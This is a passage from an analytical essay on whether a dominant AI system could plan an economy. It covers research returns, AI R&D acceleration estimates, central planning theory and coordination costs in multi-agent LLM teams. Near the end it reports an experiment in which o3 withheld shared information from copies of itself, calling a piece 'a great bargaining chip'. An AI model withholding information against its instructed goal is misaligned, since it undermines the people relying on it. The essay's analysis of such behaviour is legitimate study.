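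One of the proofs also showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. Under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can then do it in every case. Making computation a hundred times cheaper would allow somewhat larger cases to be solved, but would not remove this limit.

### Fields that need experiments

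Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for anything outside the computer, and several of these proofs came in a form that software could check. But solutions to most of the problems an economy must solve need physical tests. A chemist has to make a compound to find out whether it works, and a breeder has to grow the wheat.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula that can show how much this matters. If e is the weight of experiments in a field, the pace of progress is proportional to

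(thinking)^(1−e) × (experiments)^e

Cotra applies it to AI research, giving equal weight to researchers' labour and the computing power needed for experiments. Applying it to other fields goes beyond Cotra's use. In a field with no experiments, 100 times as much thinking makes progress 100 times faster. With equal weights, progress is 10 times faster, and with a weight of 0.8 on experiments (e = 0.8), it is only 2.5 times faster. In the growth equation, progress then slows in all three cases as the easiest ideas run out.

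The formula favors AI because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. A robot factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join it. The engineers have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and each round depends on the last. Better tools can speed this up, since an accurate simulator would let the engineers run many of the tests at once, but someone has to develop those tools first.

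Medicine is probably more like the factory than like mathematics. Returns to research on cancer and heart disease have diminished at least as steeply as the national average, and a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years. The results in mathematics are therefore best treated as an upper bound on what cheap thinking could do in other fields.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

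AI research is an intermediate case. It needs experiments, but most of them run on computers. It is also the only field whose results directly increase the supply of researchers, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual test for whether this feedback beats diminishing returns. It uses the ratio

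r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

In the growth equation, r equals λ/β when progress is steady. Suppose AI does all the research, hardware is fixed, λ is 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the equation implies an unlimited number of doublings within about 21 months. Physical limits would prevent this, but efficiency might improve enormously first.

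Returns have been high enough in at least one industry. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so research effort must have grown at about the same rate as productivity fell. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. For the whole US economy, r would be only about 0.35 if technology improved by 1.5% a year while effort grew by 4.3%. An AI system's progress could therefore accelerate if it did research on AI, but would slow down if it did research in every field on a fixed stock of hardware.

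Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, r is above 1, and AI progress could speed up dramatically within months of the full automation of AI R&D, even with no added hardware.

This estimate may be too high, because some algorithms help more when developers train larger models. In an invented example from Davidson, a company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had used only 10^25 operations with the new algorithms, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5-fold. If hardware stays fixed, the 2.5-fold gain is the relevant figure.

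Davidson thinks the real difference is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their models do not grow much in between. But in this example the growth rate falls by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. A modest error could therefore reverse the conclusion if r is near 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

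### Has AI research already accelerated?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Its central estimate, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

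*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding about them, which is the one that matters most for diminishing returns.

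Even if the estimate is right, doubling the pace of progress took far more than twice the thinking. Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve perhaps two to three times faster to double it. If thinking and experiments matter equally, the amount of thinking must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress has also been using up easy ideas for months, so Cotra's rough figure for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, this multiple must keep rising just to hold the new pace.

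An online writer with the pseudonym nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to do much research. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same change arriving a year later. If so, it is a one-off gain from a new training method and little evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. A second speed-up at Anthropic, without faster growth in computing power, would be strong evidence for METR's reading. If the pace stays at the new level, the data will fit either explanation, because in Cotra's model AI has to contribute more and more to sustain that pace.

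Acceleration could also stop for a reason that r does not capture. In Trammell's model, the amount of research that can usefully go on at once depends on current technology. If that amount grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conclusion about r still holds. If it grows more slowly, but still faster than technology advances, progress accelerates less sharply. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, without continued acceleration. Trammell considers the question important and barely studied.

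Feedback from other parts of the economy could counteract diminishing returns to research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. A real economy would stop following the model well before output became infinite, and progress would then depend on how fast the system could add energy and hardware.

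## Could one system know enough to run an economy?

A dominant AI system could probably plan an economy far better than the Soviet Union did, because machines can now collect and process much more of the necessary information. It could not be sure of finding the best possible plan, and it could not learn what people want or whether their reports are true through more computing power alone. It would probably have to leave many decisions to local parts of itself and coordinate them with something like prices.

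Economists have argued about central planning for over a century. Their dispute bears on Tainter's theory because planning is a kind of complexity. If each extra part of the economy a planner takes over brings a smaller gain and needs more organisation, planning has diminishing returns too.

### The planning debate

Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920 by arguing that a socialist planner could not allocate resources efficiently. If the state owns every mine, factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. The planner then cannot tell whether a tonne of steel would do more good in a bridge or in a tractor.

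Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board would raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus, much as a market does.

Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that this assumed the board would already have the information it needed. Much economic knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which vehicles are about to travel half empty. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts Hayek's view that the facts about a whole society are never "given" to a single mind and never can be.

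The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered linear programming and imagined applying it to the whole national economy, according to *Programming the USSR*. Linear programming finds the most valuable mix of products when resources are limited and each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions.

For example, a workshop might have 40 hours of labour and 50 metres of cloth. A coat takes 4 hours and 3 metres and is worth 10. A sheet takes 1 hour and 2 metres and is worth 4. The best plan is 6 coats and 16 sheets, worth 124. The calculation also gives each input a "shadow price", the amount one more unit would add to the total. The shadow price is 1.6 for an hour of labour and 1.2 for a metre of cloth.

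So a calculation can produce the prices that Mises thought impossible without a market. But somebody first has to supply the value of a coat, the recipe for making it and the true amount of cloth in the storeroom. A planner therefore has to collect knowledge, compute a plan from it, and get people to report honestly and work hard. AI helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

### How AI makes local knowledge portable

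Collecting data was slow work for Soviet planners. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) mentions a researcher, quoted in a 1973 book on Soviet planning, who complained that cleaning data took 90% of his time and modelling only 10%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways in which AI makes local knowledge easier to collect.

Some local knowledge was always written down, but in archives and operating records that nobody at the centre could search. Other knowledge was unspoken skill, which AI can increasingly learn from recordings of people at work, such as driving data from a fleet of cars or transcripts of experts talking to customers. AI also finds patterns that no local person knew, such as signs of fraud in millions of card payments. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now work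 out such things from its till records.

People were just as severely limited in how much information they could process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that a person reasons consciously at about 60 bits per second. At that rate, a human chief executive could not use all the facts about a large company even if they arrived instantly. An AI model can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up more as needed.

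### When does central control win?

Their model compares two ways of organising a business such as a chain of cafés. Either headquarters owns all the cafés, or each local manager owns one. Everybody then decides how much effort to put in, for example learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance. They then divide the proceeds according to how much each person adds by joining the business, averaged over all the orders in which they could have joined.

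Ownership matters because a manager who owns the café can still earn something if the deal with headquarters falls through, and so has more reason to make the effort. Headquarters can offer coordination instead. If managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that local ownership is better. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, central ownership is better whenever

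λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The symbols are:

- N, the number of local managers, each with one asset such as a café.
- K, the number of assets that headquarters can process in time to make its decisions.
- λ, the coordination gain: how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs that asset together with others. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy: the share of the return on extra effort that a manager could still get without headquarters, from 0 to 1.

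This table gives the value that λ must exceed when there are 100 managers.

| Assets headquarters can process (K) | No autonomy (α = 0) | Half (α = 0.5) | Full (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.51 | 2.02 |

With α at 0.5, a headquarters that can process only 10 cafés meets the condition for owning all 100 only if it makes effort more than 15 times as productive. If AI lets it process all 100, coordination has to raise the return on effort by just over half. That is still a large gain, and nobody has measured λ for a whole economy. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so central ownership can also be justified with a smaller gain.

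The fall from 15.1 to 1.51 makes the change look more sudden than it would be. In the model, a café that headquarters owns but cannot process gets no benefit from headquarters. Headquarters could instead own only the 10 cafés it can process and leave the other 90 to their managers. Comparing a manager's incentives for one of those 10 cafés already gives a threshold of 1.51. A rise in K would then extend central control gradually, as headquarters became able to process more cafés.

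The model shows when central control beats local control, but two assumptions prevent it from showing where the gains from extending central control run out. Processing capacity is free, and λ stays the same however many assets headquarters coordinates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. In practice, a planner would probably start with the closest links, such as a steelworks and the mine that supplies it, and would gain much less from coordinating that steelworks with a distant bakery.

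Managers who were copies of one AI with the same aims would also differ from those in the model. They would presumably work equally well whoever owned the café, so the argument for giving them ownership would no longer apply. The centre would still be limited in how much it could process.

### Has control already moved to the centre?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. By 1991 its system generated restocking orders for each store, and central rather than local managers chose what the stores sold.

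Larger firms have also gained market share. The four biggest retailers' share of the US market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four biggest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have grown larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

Mrs. Fields and Walmart are the best evidence here because they show decisions moving from shops to headquarters. The market share figures show only that firms got bigger, and a big chain can still give its shop managers plenty of freedom. Mergers explain part of the growth. Most of it came before modern AI, so it is better evidence about tills and satellites than about machine reasoning.

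None of it tests Mises's argument, either. Mrs. Fields bought flour and sold biscuits at market prices, so its headquarters could tell from the accounts whether its plan was working. A system that owned the flour mills, the shops and everything else would have no outside prices to check its plan against.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede several reasons to keep decisions local:

- **Signal delay.** Financial trading and drone combat can require a reaction within milliseconds, and radio signals take minutes to reach Mars.
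- **Rare cases.** AI learns common patterns well but has little data on unusual ones. Experienced radiologists know many rare conditions, and mistakes about these can be the most dangerous.
- **Unforeseeable contingencies.** Nobody can write instructions for every situation, so whoever is on the spot needs authority to act when something new happens.

Laws may also require humans to make some decisions, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect all these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

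Delay would be a minor problem for most planning on Earth. A signal in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world, which is too slow for steering a drone but fast enough for deciding next week's steel output. A local copy of the central system could steer the drone. Delay and surprises are therefore reasons to make decisions locally, but they don't require the local decision-maker to have a different owner.

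### Could anyone compute the plan?

Suppose the planner has all the knowledge it needs. The statistician Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, argues that it still could not compute the best plan for a whole economy in a reasonable time. For the best general methods known in 2012, the number of arithmetic steps needed to solve a linear programming problem was at most proportional to

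(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of constraints (such as the supply of cloth), and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in proportion to n, the work grows as n^3.5. A problem 1,000 times as large then takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, though Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan would take about a thousand years, even on Shalizi's assumption.

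Shalizi considers several ways out and rejects them:

- Accepting a rougher plan saves little, because the work depends only on the logarithm of the error.
- Calculating just the prices, as Lange's board might, is as hard as calculating the plan, as far as anyone knows.
- Solving separate parts of the economy independently would be much faster, but the parts are connected, if only because they all need labour.

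The computer scientist Paul Cockshott had claimed that planning was tractable after all. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott's method solves an easier problem. It adds up the inputs required once somebody has decided how much of each thing to make and chosen a single way to make it. In the workshop, the method could work out that 6 coats and 16 sheets use 40 hours and 50 metres, but it could not work out how many coats and sheets to make.

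Shalizi is right about this, but his thousand years comes from a formula for the worst case, and real problems are often much easier. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement due to faster computers and better algorithms. Another improvement of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about 12 minutes. A second improvement isn't guaranteed, but Shalizi himself describes the obstacle as one of scale rather than principle, and says that the scope for planning grows with computing power.

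A dominant system would only have to do about as well as a market to keep an economy running, and markets don't achieve the best possible plan either.

### What the new linear programming algorithm changes

In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one of several results that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. The algorithm settles a famous theoretical question but does little to make national planning easier.

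Mathematicians already had methods that were polynomial in a weaker sense. Huiberts explains that those methods may need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on how many variables and constraints the problem has.

The planner's main difficulty is the number of variables rather than the length of the numbers. In Shalizi's formula, doubling the number of variables multiplies the work by about 11, while going from an accuracy of one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. "Strongly polynomial" does not imply a lower power of n, the number of variables, so the label gives no reason to expect a plan with 12 billion variables to take less time.

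Theory is also a poor guide to the software that companies use. OpenAI's other result disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The disproof rules out a fast version of the textbook simplex method, a standard way of solving these problems. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because working versions rely on tricks that the textbook method leaves out. The smallest counterexample OpenAI constructed has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

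### Fixed costs

Real production is seldom linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and maintenance even if it carries one passenger, so the planner cannot run a tenth of a flight for a tenth of the cost. Fixed costs like this are common, and Shalizi notes that no general-purpose method can efficiently find the best plan for a problem that includes them.

Another AI result from 2026 bears on how hard such problems are. Many scheduling problems with fixed costs are at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, the widely used assumption that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables.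 But the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. In a later post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use.

But in the same post, Fortnow says he can hardly think of a practical problem, apart from breaking codes, that still needs such an algorithm. Existing solvers and machine learning handle most cases well enough, though nobody can guarantee that they find the best answer. Airlines, for example, schedule flights every day despite the fixed costs. A dominant system would likewise have to settle for good plans, often without knowing how much better the best one was.

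### Honest reports, effort and what people want

Soviet factory managers faced demotion if they missed their targets and could win bonuses or a move to Moscow if they exceeded them. If a target counted only the number of products, a manager was better off making ten million defective ones than 9,999,999 excellent ones, according to *Book Review* (2014) in its discussion of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning. Managers also had reason to lie about what their factories could do, and Shalizi thinks there is no good mathematical remedy for that.

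Here a dominant AI system might have an advantage, though this is an inference. It could check a factory's reports against its electricity use and deliveries. If copies of the system ran the factories and shared its aims, they would have no reason to hide spare capacity. But the system would lose this advantage if it rewarded each copy for its own factory's output, because that would give each copy a Soviet manager's incentive to hide capacity. The system would still depend on what people told it about themselves.

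Shalizi treats choosing the plan's goal as a separate problem. A planner needs a relative value for every good in every place, such as 10 for a coat and 4 for a sheet. A firm can aim for profit, but a whole economy cannot, since money is only a claim on what the economy produces. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would still have to fill in millions of details, each of which favours some people over others. Even a dictator would have no real opinion about most of these details.

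AI could fill in the details by predicting what each person would choose. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that such predictions work less well for people with unusual tastes. Some of the knowledge may not exist in advance. For example, a cook may not know whether fresh basil is worth the extra money until she sees it in the shop. Prediction also can't settle how much one person's wishes should count against another's, because that is a question about values.

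People also change their minds once they see the results, so a planner needs constant feedback. In a market, producers learn from what sells. A dominant system could get similar information by giving everyone an equal number of tokens to spend, though Shalizi says exchanging tokens for goods is effectively a market. The difficulty would disappear only if the economy could produce as much of everything as anyone wanted. All shadow prices would then be zero, and the planner would need only Cockshott's easier calculation. That might happen with songs and software, which cost almost nothing to copy, but is unlikely with land or electricity.

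### Does the economy outrun its planner?

AI could make the economy harder to plan while also improving the planner. Machines would design new products, negotiate unusual contracts and react to one another within seconds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Their own condition implies that a tenfold improvement in the planner makes almost no difference if the number of assets also grows tenfold. With α still at 0.5, raising headquarters' capacity from 10 to 100 and the number of assets from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold for λ only from 15.1 to 15.0.

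Computing an exact plan would be harder still. In Shalizi's formula, the work grows as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. Ten times as much computing power therefore lets a planner handle only about 1.9 times as many variables, a clear case of diminishing returns. But if a planner's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for newly sold AI chips, it could handle about 30% more variables every year. The economy would outgrow this capacity only if the number of distinct goods and places doubled in less than about two and a half years.

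That seems unlikely for steel or wheat, but possible for software and financial contracts. A dominant system could also limit the variety of products, for instance by making three kinds of pump instead of three hundred. This would make planning easier but hurt anyone whose job needed a discontinued pump.

Henry Farrell and co-authors, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that AI will end such trade-offs. They compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which make a complicated society manageable by summarising it. A price reduces everything about the production of a tonne of copper to one number, and a census reduces a family to a few boxes on a form. All such summaries, including AI models, leave something out. AI models help people manage complexity but also create more of it.

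According to the essay, developers train a model to do well on average, so it does better in common situations at the expense of rare ones. It may therefore serve small groups badly, or fail in a truly new situation, without giving any sign that something is wrong. The largest language models are also so expensive to train that developers update them infrequently.

This is a good argument against treating a trained model as a complete picture of the economy, but it is weaker against a system that also looks things up. Such a planner could check today's stock of copper in a database instead of relying on what it learned in training. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also show that AI can handle at least some new problems. But a planner that can retrieve any fact still has to choose which facts to look up, and it may not look for a problem that its summary leaves out.

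### Would it use markets inside itself?

A dominant system might avoid much of the calculation by dividing the economy into parts and letting them trade. According to Shalizi, if a planner splits its problem among many processors, each one starts to resemble a firm, and the mismatches between their plans resemble the disorder of a market. Prices would let each processor take some account of what the others need.

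The saving could be enormous. Suppose the system splits Shalizi's 12 billion variables into 1,000 regional problems of 12 million each and gives every region its own computer. The centre announces prices for shared resources such as electricity, the regions work out their plans and report how much they would use, and the centre adjusts the prices. If each round takes a second, as in Shalizi's example, even 10,000 rounds take less than three hours instead of a thousand years. (This ignores the time the regions spend communicating, and 10,000 rounds might not be enough.)

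This is close to Lange's scheme, with computers in place of factory managers. It works best when the parts have few connections, and Shalizi points out that finding a good way to divide an economy is itself a hard computational problem. A quicker alternative is to let the parts bargain in pairs. He cites work by Robert Axtell in which the time this takes grows only with the square of the problem's size, so a problem 1,000 times as large takes a million times as long instead of 30 billion times. But the result then depends on which pairs happened to trade first.

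Fixed costs can also stop internal prices from matching demand to supply. For example, a system might have ten identical aluminium smelters, each worth running only if electricity costs less than 5, but enough electricity for just six. All ten would be worth running at a price just below 5, causing a shortage, and none at a price just above it. Since no price makes exactly six smelters run, the centre has to choose the six. An internal market would therefore also need a planner, much as market economies contain large firms that plan their own operations.

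Such a system could still count as a single one. Companies charge their own departments for services without splitting into several companies, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires only a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The system would count as one if its centre could overrule the prices, move resources from one part to another and close a part down, because the market would then be just a method of calculation.

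An AI system made of profit-making parts would stop being one system if those parts could keep their earnings and use them to resist the centre. Human firms need profits partly to motivate people, but copies of an AI with the same aims could honestly report what resources were worth to them without keeping any profit. The danger would come from letting the more profitable parts expand and run themselves as they liked. After many rounds of this, the parts with the most resources might be the ones best at making profits, whether or not they still served the system's aims.

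## Do teams of AI agents still pay for coordination?

AI agents lose some efficiency to coordination, even when they are copies of one model, but how much they lose depends on the work. Thousands of agents can work together on a mathematical proof, because it divides into exact statements that a computer can check. On a task where each step depends on the one before, several agents often do worse than one.

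A dominant AI system would probably have to divide an economy among many parts of itself. If each extra part contributed less than the last because the parts had to keep one another informed, the system's own organisation would have diminishing returns to complexity.

### The arithmetic of communication

A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if every agent talks to every other, the number of conversations grows roughly with the square of the team's size. A tree, in which each agent except the top one reports to one superior, needs only n − 1 links. But a message from one branch to another must travel up the tree and down again, and each agent that passes it on can delay or distort it.

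In the following table, each superior has at most ten subordinates, and each link passes a message on intact 95% of the time.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Links in a tree | Links on the longest route | Chance that a message survives that route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 2 | 90% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 9,999 | 8 | 66% |

A team could shorten the routes by having everyone report to a single leader, but the leader would become the bottleneck. If each of 9,999 subordinates needed one minute of attention an hour, the leader would have to do about 167 hours of work every hour. Several copies of the leader could share the work, but they would have to coordinate with one another.

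As with the regulators in Yang and colleagues' model, reducing the resources needed for communication raises the limit on size without removing it. Suppose each agent produces 1 unit and each pair uses 0.01 units to stay in touch. The net output of n agents is n − 0.01n(n − 1)/2, which peaks at about 50 units with 100 agents and falls to zero with 201. If each pair uses a hundredth as much, the peak rises to about 5,000 units with 10,000 agents. In both cases, the team with the highest net output uses about half of what it produces on communication.

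In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested whether teams of AI agents have a best size. The title refers to a book in which Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. They gave eight web development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents running Kimi K2 Turbo, a now outdated model, and counted tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

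The task stayed the same while total token use kept rising with team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. It is therefore misleading to treat eight agents as the most efficient team size, as Wu and colleagues do. The larger teams may have built better software, but token counts don't measure software quality.

### Why copies might do better

The main argument that AI could avoid most of these coordination problems comes from Dwarkesh Patel's essay on automated firms. A human chief executive knows a large company mainly through filtered reports and meetings, and human employees cannot merge what they know. An automated firm could copy its best workers with all their skills, and a central AI could learn from everything the copies saw.

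In the example above, this would reduce the loss at each link. If each link garbled 0.5% of messages instead of 5%, 96% would arrive intact even over the eight-link route in a team of 10,000.

Patel's argument assumes that copies would understand one another and want the same thing. Experiments on teams of agents give reasons to doubt both assumptions, although most of these experiments used models that are now outdated.

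### One agent or several on the same budget?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now outdated, on six sets of tasks. The agents in a team either had a coordinator, talked as equals, did both, or worked separately and pooled their results. Every configuration had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

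| Task | Type of team | Result compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | With a coordinator | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing | Equals | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game | All types | 39% to 70% worse |

A financial question often divides into parts that agents can research separately. But in the planning game, each step limits which steps can follow, so agents that split up the work need to know almost everything the others have done.

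Teams also tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time, a team can gain at most 20 percentage points, and it still has to coordinate. As models improve, they will need less help with today's tasks, and teams will be most useful on harder ones. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results.

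Mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that passed on messages and checked the work. A layer of management can therefore be worth adding even when all the workers are AI agents.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of efficiency, but they understate how well teams could do if computation were plentiful. Ten agents sharing a fixed budget get a tenth each, so each has less room to think and more agents to communicate with. With plentiful computation, each could have a full budget, which would probably help most with tasks like the financial ones. It would help less with planning, where an agent cannot start a step until it knows the result of the last one.

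### Copies make the same mistakes

Ten people who make the same mistake are no more useful as a check than one. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent opinions a team of agents really contains. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. For a team of N agents, the effective number is

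N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ = cN^(−β)

Here ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. The parameter c sets the overall level of agreement, and β measures how quickly agreement falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective number cannot exceed 1/c, however many agents join. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team.

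Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 agents answer the same question and then revise their answers twice. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and outdated model. On arithmetic word problems, agents that saw one another's answers had a c of 0.57 and a β of about 0. Agents that reconsidered without seeing the others' answers had a c of 0.33 to 0.43 (the table uses 0.33) and a β of about 0.25.

| Agents | Effective number, with debate | Effective number, without debate |
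|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 30 |

(The last row extends the formula far beyond the 30 agents they tested.)

Debate makes agents conform. In one model, the effect depends on the number of colleagues each agent hears from multiplied by the number of rounds, so two rounds with five colleagues remove about as much disagreement as one round with ten. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a similar tendency in 1,000 agents choosing between two meaningless options, who began to agree although nobody had told them to or rewarded them for it. This tendency would be useful for settling on a common file format but harmful in a jury.

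Agents can agree without any loss, since 30 perfect agents would all give the same correct answer and count as one opinion. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether the agents were right and wrong on the same questions, and found a ceiling on that measure in every condition. Of the changes they tested, only mixing different models raised the ceiling.

This is a problem for Patel's argument. Identical copies may understand one another easily, but they are poor at catching one another's errors. A dominant AI system might therefore keep several different models to check its work, and it would then lose some of the ease of communication that copies have. (This is an inference, since the experiment covered exam questions rather than management.)

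*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as a team grows. The teams had one to eight agents and ran on Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5, both outdated models. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each read everything said so far. The smaller versions of these models did worse in teams from the start. The larger versions usually did best in a team of moderate size.

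The evidence for the fall in accuracy is weak. With the larger Qwen model, accuracy in abstract algebra was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues found a larger drop, of 14 answers out of 51, when they went from one Llama agent to eight on logical reasoning.

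The increase in how much agents must read is more certain. If two agents speak three times each and read all the earlier messages before each turn, they produce six messages and do 15 readings. Eight agents produce 24 messages and do 276 readings, which is about 18 times as much reading for four times as many agents.

### Copies can fail to help one another

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. In their simulated company, ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. Agents can ask for pieces they lack, and they keep any piece they share. All ten run on the same model and have instructions to maximise the company's total revenue.

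With perfect cooperation, the company completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, but OpenAI's o3 completed only 34. o3 reached 95% of the perfect score when software answered every request automatically, but 15% when software sent the requests and o3 only had to answer them. o3 could do the work but often withheld information, and in its private reasoning it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output.

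So ten copies of one model did not reliably cooperate, even though they shared a goal and had no reason to compete. All eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested date from 2025 and are outdated, and Gemini's much better result shows that the problem is avoidable. But developers cannot assume that copies of the same model will cooperate.

The team then doubled the company to 20 agents, which raised the perfect score to about 400.

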